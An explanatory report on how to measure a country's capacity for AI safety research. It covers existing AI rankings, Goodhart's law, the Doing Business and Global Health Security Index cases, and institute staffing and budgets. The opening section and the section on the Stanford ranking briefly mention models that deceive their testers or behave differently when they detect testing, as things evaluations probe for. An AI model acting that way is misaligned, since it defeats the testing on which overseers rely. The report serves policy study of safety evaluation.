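# Indicators of a Country's Capacity for AI Safety Research

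## What safety capacity means and what existing country rankings count

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. Researchers learn about a model largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might check whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Since late 2023, several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February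 2025, and the United States has renamed its equivalent, which is part of the Commerce Department, twice.

Many organisations rank countries on AI, mostly by publications, investment, computing power and policy documents. The narrower question for safety is whether a country's own experts could tell if a new frontier model released next month was dangerous, and whether anyone would act on their answer.

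Safety capacity is a country's ability to discover dangerous properties of advanced AI systems, develop remedies and get the findings acted on. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so comparing countries requires indicators, which are regularly measured numbers or grades that stand in for it. Indicators are easier to choose once the ability is divided into parts.

### The parts of safety capacity

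The most obvious part of a country's safety capacity is its people: evaluators with the technical skill to design, run and interpret tests, and researchers who can work on remedies for the problems those tests find. Both groups need resources, chiefly salaries and enough computing power for serious tests, which may involve running a model thousands of times.

Two institutes with equal staff and budgets can still differ enormously in what they can discover, because money does not buy access to models. Anyone can test a model through its public interface after release. A tester with pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it, can find a problem while there is still time to fix it. A tester who holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can also inspect its internal workings or remove its safeguards to find out what it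 could do without them.

Testers also need someone to collect and study AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or (in wider definitions) nearly did. Without that record, they have to guess what to look for. Safety capacity also includes research results (methods, findings and remedies) that other people can check and use, and the freedom to report them. Evaluators who would lose a job or a contract by publishing bad news may not report what they find. Even a published finding changes little unless it reaches someone with the power to delay a release or demand a fix.

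These parts are poor substitutes for one another. A hundred skilled evaluators without access to unreleased models will mostly evaluate models after release, and early access is of little use to an institute with nobody who can run the tests.

### Capacity in a country and capacity a government can direct

It is hard to decide whether a country's safety capacity should include staff at private AI laboratories. They have the best access to the models and find many of the problems, so leaving them out would give a misleading picture, particularly of the United States. But their employer decides what they test, what they may publish and when, so a government cannot get an independent opinion on a company's model from that company's staff.

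There are two quantities to measure: the capacity located in a country, whoever employs it, and the capacity its public institutions can direct through employment, contracts or legal powers. Suppose a country called Northland has 600 evaluators, of whom 570 work for AI companies and 30 for the state, and another called Southland has 200, of whom 150 work for the state. Northland has three times as much located capacity as Southland, but Southland has five times as much publicly directed capacity.

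Located capacity and publicly directed capacity can each exist without the other. A government can hire a foreign firm to run its evaluations, which gives it capacity to direct that lies outside its borders. A laboratory can also be in one country and belong to a company in another, as Google DeepMind in London belongs to the American company Alphabet. Located capacity is the better guide to the chance that somebody, somewhere, notices a dangerous property, but only publicly directed capacity measures a government's ability to get an answer that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. An indicator that mixes the two will overrate countries with large AI industries.

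Independently of this distinction, indicators can measure inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are the staff, budgets, computing power and access that go into the work. Outputs are what the work produces, such as published evaluations, papers and incident reports. Outcomes are the changes in the world that justify the effort, such as a developer repairing a model's safeguards before release after evaluators find that it gives real help with a weapon. Inputs are the easiest to count and outcomes the hardest, partly because a good outcome is usually something that did not happen. A country with excellent testers would be expected to go a year without an AI disaster, but a country with no testers could do the same by luck.

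### What the general rankings measure

The best-known country rankings of AI are composite indexes, which rescale, weight and combine several indicators into a single score. Five are most relevant here, and they differ considerably in how closely they relate to safety.

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares the amount of AI activity in 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition with 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. Most of the indicators concern research and industry, such as journal papers, patents, notable models, private investment, hiring rates and supercomputers. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) presents the current release, which has fewer indicators and data through 2024. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promises another update by the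 end of 2026.

Of the eight pillars in the 2024 edition, only Responsible AI touches safety research directly. Each of its six indicators counts submissions on responsible-AI topics, by country, at a different academic conference. The topics include privacy, fairness, explainability, security and safety, so a paper on biased credit scoring adds as much to the count as a paper on models that deceive their testers. Fattorini and colleagues do not intend the counts to represent a country's responsible-AI work fully, and they included the pillar partly to encourage others to contribute better measures. They gave it less weight in the ranking than they thought the subject deserved because the data covered some countries much better than others.

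Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Its 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. This wider scope led to the addition of a pillar called Resilience, which covers how a government handles the social, economic and environmental strains of AI and whether it monitors new risks to national safety and security.

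Resilience is the closest this index comes to measuring safety capacity, but the two are still far apart. Denmark ranks first on resilience with 90.0. Austria (79.7) is slightly ahead of the United States (78.3), where most of the world's frontier laboratories are, and Kenya (70.7) is ahead of Canada, the Netherlands and Israel. These scores may be reasonable measures of social and economic preparation, but they would be a very odd guide to which countries could examine a new frontier model and find its flaws. Iida and colleagues mention safety institutes in their regional commentary, noting for instance that Kenya is the only country in sub-Saharan Africa in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which such institutes cooperate. But membership doesn't show how many people an institute employs or what they can test.

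Several Beijing institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, produced the AGILE Index with Chinese state funding. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates 40 countries on 43 indicators, on the principle that governance should keep pace with AI development. It has the most material on safety of the five rankings. It uses incident counts from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It also tracks papers on AI governance, a category that includes safety themes. These papers made up about 14% of AI publications in 2024, and 54% of them came from the United States and China. The index also records which countries take part in international bodies and summits, including the network of safety institutes.

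Zeng and colleagues count low exposure to AI risk in a country's favour. This is sensible if the incident data are complete, but a country where nobody records incidents would look safer than it is. Participation measures attendance. France, Japan and South Korea took part in every international event on the list, which is evidence of diplomatic effort more than of testing skill.

A country's AGILE score can also change for reasons that have little to do with its testers. China narrowly overtook the United States for first place in 2025, and *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) gives the two scores as 70.1 and 69.9. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, citing the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. The order had required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government,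 so the repeal did affect access, but it did not immediately change the number or skill of American evaluators.

The other two rankings are less closely related to safety capacity. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* describes the 2024 Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, as a ranking of 83 countries by investment, innovation and implementation. It has 122 indicators, many of them not specific to AI. Levy Yeyati says the index reflects a venture capitalist's view, in which countries score well if start-ups, talent and commercial products flourish there.

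The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and measures whether an economy could absorb AI. The indicators that Puerta Pereira lists include fixed telephone lines, postal reliability, the share of graduates in science and engineering, wage flexibility and the mean tariff rate. The index's "regulation and ethics" dimension consists of how well the law adapts to digital business models, plus general measures of government effectiveness and citizens' voice. Those last two have some bearing on whether a government would act on a warning, but they are not specific to AI.

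The table below lists the indicators in these rankings that come closest to each part of safety capacity. Oxford's Resilience pillar is too broad to fit in any one row.

| Part of safety capacity | Nearest indicator in a general ranking | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI researchers (AGILE); AI talent and hiring (Stanford) | How many of them can evaluate a frontier model |
| Resources | Supercomputers and their performance (Stanford, AGILE) | Budgets and computing time that testers can use |
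| Access | Membership of the network of safety institutes (AGILE) | Whether developers let a country's testers in before release |
| Knowledge of failures | Incident counts (AGILE) | Whether anyone investigates the incidents |
| Research results | Responsible-AI papers (Stanford); governance papers (AGILE) | Published evaluations, and remedies that developers adopted |
| Freedom to report | Citizens' voice and government accountability (IMF) | Protection for evaluators with unwelcome findings |

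Existing rankings measure access and freedom to report least well. The entries in those rows are only loosely related to either, and a country could improve on both entries without its evaluators seeing one more model or publishing one more result. For people and resources, the rankings count a large population (AI researchers, supercomputers) in which the safety-related part is small and may not grow with the whole. Nearly all the entries in the middle column describe capacity located in a country, and none separates a government's own testers from those employed by companies. One attempt to rank countries on safety itself is the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from the group behind AGILE.

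### How far the rankings agree

The general rankings do not put countries in much the same order, so there is little reason to assume that they reflect a common strength that safety capacity goes along with. The economist Levy Yeyati compared the Stanford, Tortoise, Oxford and IMF scores with those of the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, a general measure of digitalisation. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, a human-rights benchmark, lowered the average to 0.33.

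Two pairs of indices correlate more closely than the average: Stanford and Tortoise at 0.88, and Oxford and the IMF at 0.93. Stanford and Tortoise mostly measure a country's AI industry and research. The IMF index and the Oxford editions before the redesign mostly measured how well a state and an economy function. Correlations across the two pairs are much weaker, such as 0.32 for Stanford and the IMF. Countries that are strong in one respect and middling in the other therefore have ranks that vary widely between indices. The ranks below come from Levy Yeyati, except for the last column, which gives the redesigned Oxford index.

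| Country | Stanford (of 36) | Tortoise (of 83) | Earlier Oxford (of 183) | IMF | AGILE (of 40) | Oxford 2025 (of 195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 23 | 29 | 1 | 8 |
| India | 4 | 10 | 45 | 65 | 34 | 27 |
| Estonia | 32 | 32 | 21 | 5 | not rated | 21 |

Some of this disagreement is smaller than it looks. The lists differ in length, so Estonia's rank of 32nd is near the bottom of Stanford's list but in the upper half of Tortoise's. Levy Yeyati also points out that the rankings cover different countries and use data from different years. Correlations tend to be lower across 36 mostly rich countries than across the whole world, where the large gap between rich and poor countries makes measures of development correlate more strongly. But these explanations don't make the rankings reliable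 evidence about China, which ranks first or second on three lists and outside the top twenty on two.

The indexes' component scores are more informative about safety. The Oxford and IMF scores for infrastructure correlate at 0.92, but agreement on governance is mixed. Oxford's score for governance and ethics correlates at 0.85 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics, but at only 0.15 with AGILE's score for governance instruments, such as laws, strategies and participation in international bodies. Teams can count cables and data centres, but they each have to define good AI governance before they can score it, and the same is largely true of safety capacity.

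Levy Yeyati traces the divergence to several causes, including conflicting definitions of AI readiness and a tendency to measure whatever is easy to measure. A country scores higher if it has documentation in English or a national strategy, even an unfunded one. Governments respond to these scores. Saudi Arabia's strategy for data and AI, for example, aims for a place among the world's top 15 countries in AI. Such targets make the scores vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.

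Even within a single index, a country's rank can change sharply from one edition to the next. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford ranking between 2024 and 2025. Iida and colleagues link the rise to growing evidence of Chinese capabilities, and they think the true position is probably even higher, because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. But the index also added a question and adopted a new set of indicators that year, and readers can't separate the two effects using the published ranks. Oxford Insights also released the 2025 results in December with incorrect scores, which it replaced in January. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported December ranks of 8th for South Korea, 26th for Taiwan and 49th for the Philippines. The corrected ranks are 5th, 31st and 43rd.

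## How to judge whether an indicator can be trusted

China rose 15 places in a year in one general ranking, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise was real. More specialised indicators of safety capacity can mislead in the same way, so each needs to pass three tests before anyone relies on it.

The most basic test is whether the indicator rises when a country's people get better at finding and fixing dangerous properties of AI systems, and falls when they get worse. A count of everyone who works at an AI safety institute tracks that ability only loosely, because hiring a press officer raises it as much as hiring an evaluator.

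Another test is how hard it would be for a government to raise the number without raising capacity. A few officials can write a national AI safety strategy in a few months, even if nobody ever carries it out. Building a team that finds flaws other testers have missed takes much longer, and there is no obvious shortcut.

Finally, an indicator has to be comparable across countries, which requires data from many of them for the same period and under the same definition. One institute's excellent annual report is little use for comparison if 40 other governments publish nothing or count part-time advisers as evaluators. A country with no published data may still have some capacity, since an intelligence agency may test models without announcing it.

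Few indicators do well on all three tests. Documents, memberships and papers are easy to count for a hundred countries, but governments can produce them with the least effort. Watching evaluators at work would reveal far more, but someone would have to arrange it in each country.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Economists and social scientists worried about easy ways to improve a number long before anyone ranked countries on AI. In the 1970s, central banks tried to steer their economies through the money supply, relying on its past relationship with prices and incomes. Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist, recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway. But the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that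 a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in the same decade, perhaps before Goodhart did. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Chicago, one of his examples, people trusted the census more than the election results, although the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Jobs and money depended on the vote, so people had a reason to tamper with it. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

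These statements cover several ways a measure can fail without separating them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The examples below from national AI safety work are hypothetical.

The regressional variant occurs even when nobody cheats. An imperfect measure is the true quantity plus some error, so whoever ranks first probably has both a high true value and a lucky error. Suppose a foundation wants to support the country with the best testers and picks the one whose institute published the most evaluations last year. The institute is probably good, but several delayed reports may also have happened to come out that year, and its count will probably be lower the following year. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem.

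In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, countries pursuing high scores move beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the indicator and capacity. Among institutes with 20 to 100 evaluators, the larger ones might well find more flaws. But a government that hired 2,000 evaluators in a year to top the ranking would run out of qualified applicants and have to take people who had never tested a model. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle.

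The causal variant arises when someone intervenes on a measure that used to be a by-product of what mattered. If developers mostly give pre-deployment access to testers whose skill they respect, the number of access agreements is a rough sign of skill. If a government then required every developer by law to sign an agreement with its institute, the access might be very useful, but the number of agreements would no longer be evidence of the testers' skill.

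Adversarial failures come from people pursuing their own aims. If a finance ministry sets an institute's budget by its number of evaluators, the institute has a reason to call its procurement staff evaluators. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type of failure a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

The right remedy depends on which variant is at work. Using several years of data reduces the effect of luck on a league table, but it doesn't correct wrong job titles among procurement staff.

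### How much gaming a score can absorb

A toy model gives a sense of the sizes involved. All the figures in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that each country's score is the sum of three independent parts:

score = capacity + gaming + noise

A country's score can be modeled as the sum of its capacity, gaming (points gained without becoming more capable) and noise (honest errors and luck). In this example, the three parts are independent, capacity has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 across countries, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the parts are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Without gaming, the variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the score's correlation with capacity is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If gaming also has a standard deviation of 1, the variance rises to 2.25 and the correlation falls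 to 1/√2.25, or about 0.67.

If all the parts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), we can also calculate how often the more capable of two randomly chosen countries has the higher score. Random guessing would identify the more capable country half the time.

| Gaming | Correlation of score with capacity | Pairs of countries in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 85% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.82 | 80% |
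| Standard deviation 1 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Standard deviation 1, with weaker countries gaming more (correlation of −0.5 with capacity) | 0.45 | 65% |

Gaming distorts a ranking when some governments pad their scores more than others, since equal padding would leave the order unchanged. The bottom row of the table, which doesn't assume that gaming is independent of real capacity, may be the most realistic, because a country with little real capacity has the most to gain from looking better than it is.

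Averaging scores over several years does little to correct for gaming. If the errors were independent from year to year, averaging four years of scores would halve the standard deviation of the noise. Without gaming, this would raise the correlation from 0.89 to 0.97. But a government that pads its figures once will probably do it every year. If gaming is constant over time, with a standard deviation of 1 across countries, the same averaging would raise the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.70.

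This is why indicators that are hard to fake are more reliable. A government that cares about its rank will inflate its score until gaining another point takes more effort than the point is worth to it. If inflating the score is easy, ambitious governments pull ahead of indifferent ones for reasons unrelated to capacity. Making it harder reduces gaming everywhere and moves the scores towards the top row of the table. A government that would need as much effort to fake capacity as to build it might as well build it.

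An indicator is useful if a high score is much harder to achieve for a country that lacks capacity than for one that has it. Expense alone doesn't make an indicator hard to fake. Hosting an international AI summit costs a lot of money, but a country with no evaluators can do it as easily as a country with hundreds.

### The end of the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report is a well-documented example of what can happen to a ranking that governments care about. From 2004, the Bank compared countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. According to *Doing Business*, a review for the Bank by the outside economists Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), the index covered 191 countries and eleven topics. The Bank had cited or used it in 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion.

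The index did very well on comparability, but what it tracked was less clear. Experts estimated how much time and money a hypothetical firm would need to obey all the rules, even in countries where real firms ignored them. The Bank could cite published research for nine of the eleven topics, but most of it showed only that countries with better scores had better outcomes at one point in time. Alfaro and colleagues found only one cited paper that tested whether outcomes improved when the indicator did.

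The ranking was easy to manipulate. According to Alfaro and colleagues, some governments reportedly changed minor technical rules that counted towards their rank. Bank staff also believed that officials in several countries had told the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the data what to answer. The Bank often relied on only one or two experts per topic in a country, so there were few people to pressure.

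The manipulation that ended the ranking happened inside the Bank. Lawyers hired by the Bank reconstruct it almost day by day in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). In October 2017 the Doing Business team had finished its next edition, in which China fell from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank for months, and the Bank was in sensitive negotiations with its member governments over more capital.

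Aides to the Bank's president had the team work out what China's rank would be with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Managers dropped that idea for political reasons. They also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average, but that would also have helped China's competitors. A small group then searched for individual data points that were debatable and changed three of them. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and reading it more generously would not change any other country's score.

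Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* reports that the result was a score of 65.3 instead of 64.5, and 78th place instead of 85th. A difference of less than one point changed the rank by seven places because scores in the middle of the ranking are close together.

Machen and colleagues attribute the changes to pressure from the president's staff and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser. Georgieva disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role, according to her statement in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*. The lawyers also describe changes to the 2020 edition that moved Saudi Arabia past Jordan to the top of a list of the most improved countries and took away credit for reforms from Azerbaijan. Nine of the 15 Doing Business staff told the Bank's auditors that managers had pressed them to manipulate data, and eight of them had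 done so. Meanwhile, the Bank was selling advice on how to score better, including to China and Saudi Arabia.

In December 2020 the World Bank published corrections for four countries and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). It ended the series the following September, on the day it released the lawyers' findings (World Bank, 2021).

A ranking of safety capacity would have some of the same weak points. Grades that rest on judgement, such as whether a country's testing arrangements are "adequate", are the easiest to revise quietly, because more than one answer can be defended. An organisation that scored governments on AI safety while selling them advice would have the same conflict of interest as the Bank. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing the anonymised raw data so that outsiders could reproduce every score, and dropping the overall index and the country ranks.

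There is evidence that rankings prompt real reform, as their defenders argue. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group recognises a "powerful motivational effect" of such indicators, especially when they produce country rankings. Alfaro and colleagues accept that some governments made constructive changes to raise their scores, but add that others resisted sound technical advice because the index favoured deregulation.

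Even real reforms did not always achieve much. Alfaro and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which two World Bank economists, Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie, examined a decade of efforts to make registration easier and cheaper for very small firms. Most of these policies increased the number of registered firms only modestly, if at all. The Independent Evaluation Group praises the indicators' power to motivate but advises the Bank against making them the explicit objective of its reform projects.

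The case for rankings depends a good deal on how hard it is to fake improvement. A ranking does the most good when the easiest way to move up is to actually improve. If a government could move up only by securing more time for its evaluators before each model's release, its desire to look good would give it a reason to secure that time.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Even when the data are honest, someone has to check whether an index measures what its makers intend. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It was published in October 2019 and ranked the United States first. The COVID-19 pandemic began around the same time and gave the index an unusually direct test.

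Agreement between two indicators is weak evidence that either of them predicts anything. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study from 2020, compared countries' scores on two measures of health preparedness with their COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July of that year. A good measure of preparedness should have had a clearly negative correlation with deaths. Both had positive correlations, 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, in which visiting experts assess a country's health defences. Yet the two sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.82.

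Part of the problem was timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates over time in the major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, better scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have expected.

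The larger dispute was whether to count the deaths that governments officially attribute to COVID-19 or excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. *Exploring the Gap Between Excess Mortality and COVID-19 Deaths in 67 Countries* shows that official COVID-19 deaths in 2020 came to 23% of excess deaths in Albania, 37% in Bolivia and 103% in Belgium. A country with good laboratories and records gets a higher preparedness score, but it also reports more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it looks worse beside a country that misses most of them. Age also affects the death toll, because COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people, who make up a larger share of the population in most rich countries.

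*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 2024 study, corrected for these problems one at a time while holding national income constant. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10% higher GHS score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for incomplete data, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, with 10% fewer. The first two estimates are statistically indistinguishable from no effect and the last is borderline, so the study is better evidence that the choice of outcome matters than that the index works.

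*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) provided firmer support. It used excess deaths and adjusted for under-reporting and age. The analysis covered 183 countries, according to PHCC, a New Zealand public-health research centre. According to the GHS Index website, the vast majority of well-prepared countries had lower mortality than less prepared ones. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, so it would be useful for other teams to repeat the work, though the adjustments address a real flaw in the earlier studies.

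Later work raised a different doubt, that the index may measure prosperity rather than preparedness. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across the whole sample, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, and within each group the link was weaker and, in most years, not statistically significant. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, and the sample leans towards richer countries. Even so, Jang and colleagues conclude that such indexes may be better signs of general institutional strength than predictors of deaths among countries at a similar level of development. An index of AI safety capacity would also need to be tested among similarly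 developed countries, because rich countries with capable governments will tend to score well on almost any index.

It would be harder to carry out. AI safety has no counterpart to excess deaths, since nobody knows how much harm to expect from AI in a given country.

The adjustments did not explain why the United States did so poorly. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, find that better-prepared countries generally had lower mortality, but that the United States did much worse than other countries with high scores. They call for more research into why it did not make better use of its pre-pandemic advantages.

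## Evaluator headcount, funding and computing power

Comparisons of safety institutes usually begin with staff and money, because an institute needs both to produce findings. These inputs are harder to count than they look. A government can truthfully describe the same team as 120 people or as 40, and it has even more freedom in choosing a budget figure.

### What counts as one evaluator

Institutes tend to report "staff" or "technical staff" without saying how many are evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute says on its website that it has over 100 technical staff. Their work includes testing models, writing free testing software called Inspect, and studying how to make models behave as intended. People who write testing software belong in a count of evaluators because tests must be built before they can be run. Those who study how to make models behave as intended also add to safety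 capacity, but a country could have many of them and still be unable to examine a new model. The institute's figure may therefore overstate its number of evaluators.

A usable count also needs a unit, a date and a rule for borrowed staff. The natural unit is the full-time equivalent, which counts two half-time staff as one and a professor who works one day a week as 0.2. The count should include only posts filled on a single day, such as the last day of the financial year.

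Borrowed staff, or secondees, are harder to count. A university or ministry that lends out an expert may still count that person as its own, so a national total can include the same evaluator twice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, mentions a stopgap for the US centre in which other agencies would lend it staff and keep paying them. These staff would not appear in the centre's budget, and they would leave when their agencies wanted them back. An expert on loan from an AI company may also have a conflict of interest, because the institute may have to evaluate a model made by the company the expert will return to. Secondees are best listed separately, with their home employers.

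An invented institute shows how much these choices matter.

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| All approved posts | 120 |
| Filled posts (20 are vacant) | 100 |
| Technical staff (35 people work on policy, operations or communications) | 65 |
| Evaluators (15 of the technical staff work on remedies) | 50 |
| Evaluators in full-time equivalents (several work part-time) | 46 |
| Evaluators on the institute's own payroll (6 are secondees) | 40 |

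Each of these numbers is defensible, but 46 best measures what the institute can do this month, and 40 is a safer guide to next year.

Turnover reduces the real headcount further. If 30% of evaluators leave each year, each post stays empty for six months, and each replacement needs three months to become useful, the team loses nine months of work per departure and operates at about 78% of full capacity. With 10% turnover, it would operate at about 93%. AI companies want the same people and can pay them more, so departures are a serious risk for any public institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions departures from the US centre, which also lacks a permanent leader, but gives no number.

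Seniority is the hardest attribute to capture in a headcount. Ten people who have each spent five years inside a frontier laboratory will probably notice things that ten recent graduates miss. The British institute tried to convey this by adding up its recruits' experience. According to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank survey, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined frontier-laboratory experience by the time of its first progress report, 81 days after its founding. This total is some indication of quality, but one veteran of 20 years adds as much to it as 20 people with a year each.

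CFG also looked at how quickly institutes filled senior technical posts. The US centre had a head of AI safety within 74 days of announcing its leadership. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law and serves as its safety institute, had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist after 104 days. Outsiders can easily check whether such posts are filled, and it is hard to build a testing team without someone who knows whom to hire.

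### Staff and money in ten governments

The table below gives staff and budget figures for ten governments. A dash means the table lacks a figure, though the government may well have published one.

The British staff figure comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), and the four-year allocation comes from the UK government's breakdown of its research budget. HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million in October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American figure comes from the Associated Press. The remaining entries come from CFG and are at least two years old.

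| Body | Staff | Money | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Over 100 technical | £240 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30, plus £120 million with no stated period | July 2026 (staff), October 2026 (the £120 million) |
| US centre | — | $10 million a year | November 2026 |
| EU AI Office | — | €46.5 million to set up | 2024 |
| Japan | — | Unclear, according to CFG | 2024 |
| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | — | S$50 million to set up | 2022 |
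| South Korea | — | — | — |
| Canada | — | C$50 million for 2024 to 2029 | 2024 |
| Australia | — | — | — |
| India | — | — | — |
| China | — | — | — |

Only the British, American and Canadian entries can be converted into yearly budgets, which are about £60 million, $10 million and C$10 million respectively. A setup grant is a poor guide to what an institute can spend several years later, and CFG could not tell how much of Singapore's grant was left by 2024.

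The bodies in the table also do different jobs. The EU AI Office drafts codes of practice and enforces the AI Act, so its budget pays for a good deal of legal work. CFG argued in 2024 that the Office was not really a safety institute, and that a separate body might do the testing better. France, which is not in the table, gave the work to two existing organisations, a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory. When existing organisations share the work, anyone compiling a national headcount has to decide which of their employees to include.

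Even the American entry covers only part of the capacity the US government can call on. IFP expects the centre to develop tests that require chemical, biological or nuclear expertise with other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the specialists. A full count of publicly directed capacity would include the hours these specialists spend on AI, which would be in the departments' own records if anyone tracked them.

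Estimates of the worldwide safety workforce are even rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, adds up estimates for individual organisations to get about 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 of them in technical work. The total depends heavily on which employees of large AI companies count as safety staff, and the field has probably grown since. Even if the technical workforce were now twice as large, the UK institute's staff would make up about one in twelve of it. Because the field is so small, one institute's hiring round or a dozen resignations can change a country's position.

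### Announced, allocated and spent money

A minister announces a sum of public money, a parliament or ministry allocates it to a body for a particular year, and the body spends it. At each stage, the money can be reduced, delayed or redirected to another purpose. Six figures for the British and American institutes illustrate the problem.

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The US centre's yearly allocation |
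| About $15 million | The same allocation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $27 million | The president's request to Congress for the 2027 financial year |
| £66 million | The UK institute's yearly funding, according to its website |
| £240 million | The UK institute's allocation over four years |
| £120 million | An addition announced in October 2026 |

The two lower American figures differ because IFP includes borrowed money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million to the centre for the 2026 financial year. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. IFP adds half the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million. The fund made the loan for a narrower purpose, before the centre received most of its present duties, but IFP counts it because the work overlaps. The $15 million figure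 is better for estimating how many tests the centre could run in 2026, but the $10 million figure is better for estimating how many permanent staff it could safely hire, since the loan runs out.

The $27 million is a request, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Five weeks into the 2027 financial year, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million. Congress may provide more, but a comparison based on the request would count evaluators the United States does not yet have the money to employ.

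The British figure has a different defect: HM Treasury announced £120 million of "additional" investment in the institute without giving a period, although the same announcement promises £10 million "per year" for studying how AI will change jobs. If the institute received all £120 million in a single year, its budget would triple that year, from about £60 million to £180 million. Spread over the last three years of the existing settlement, the money would raise the budget to £100 million a year, and spread over ten years, to £72 million. Nobody can estimate how many staff it would fund until the government states the period.

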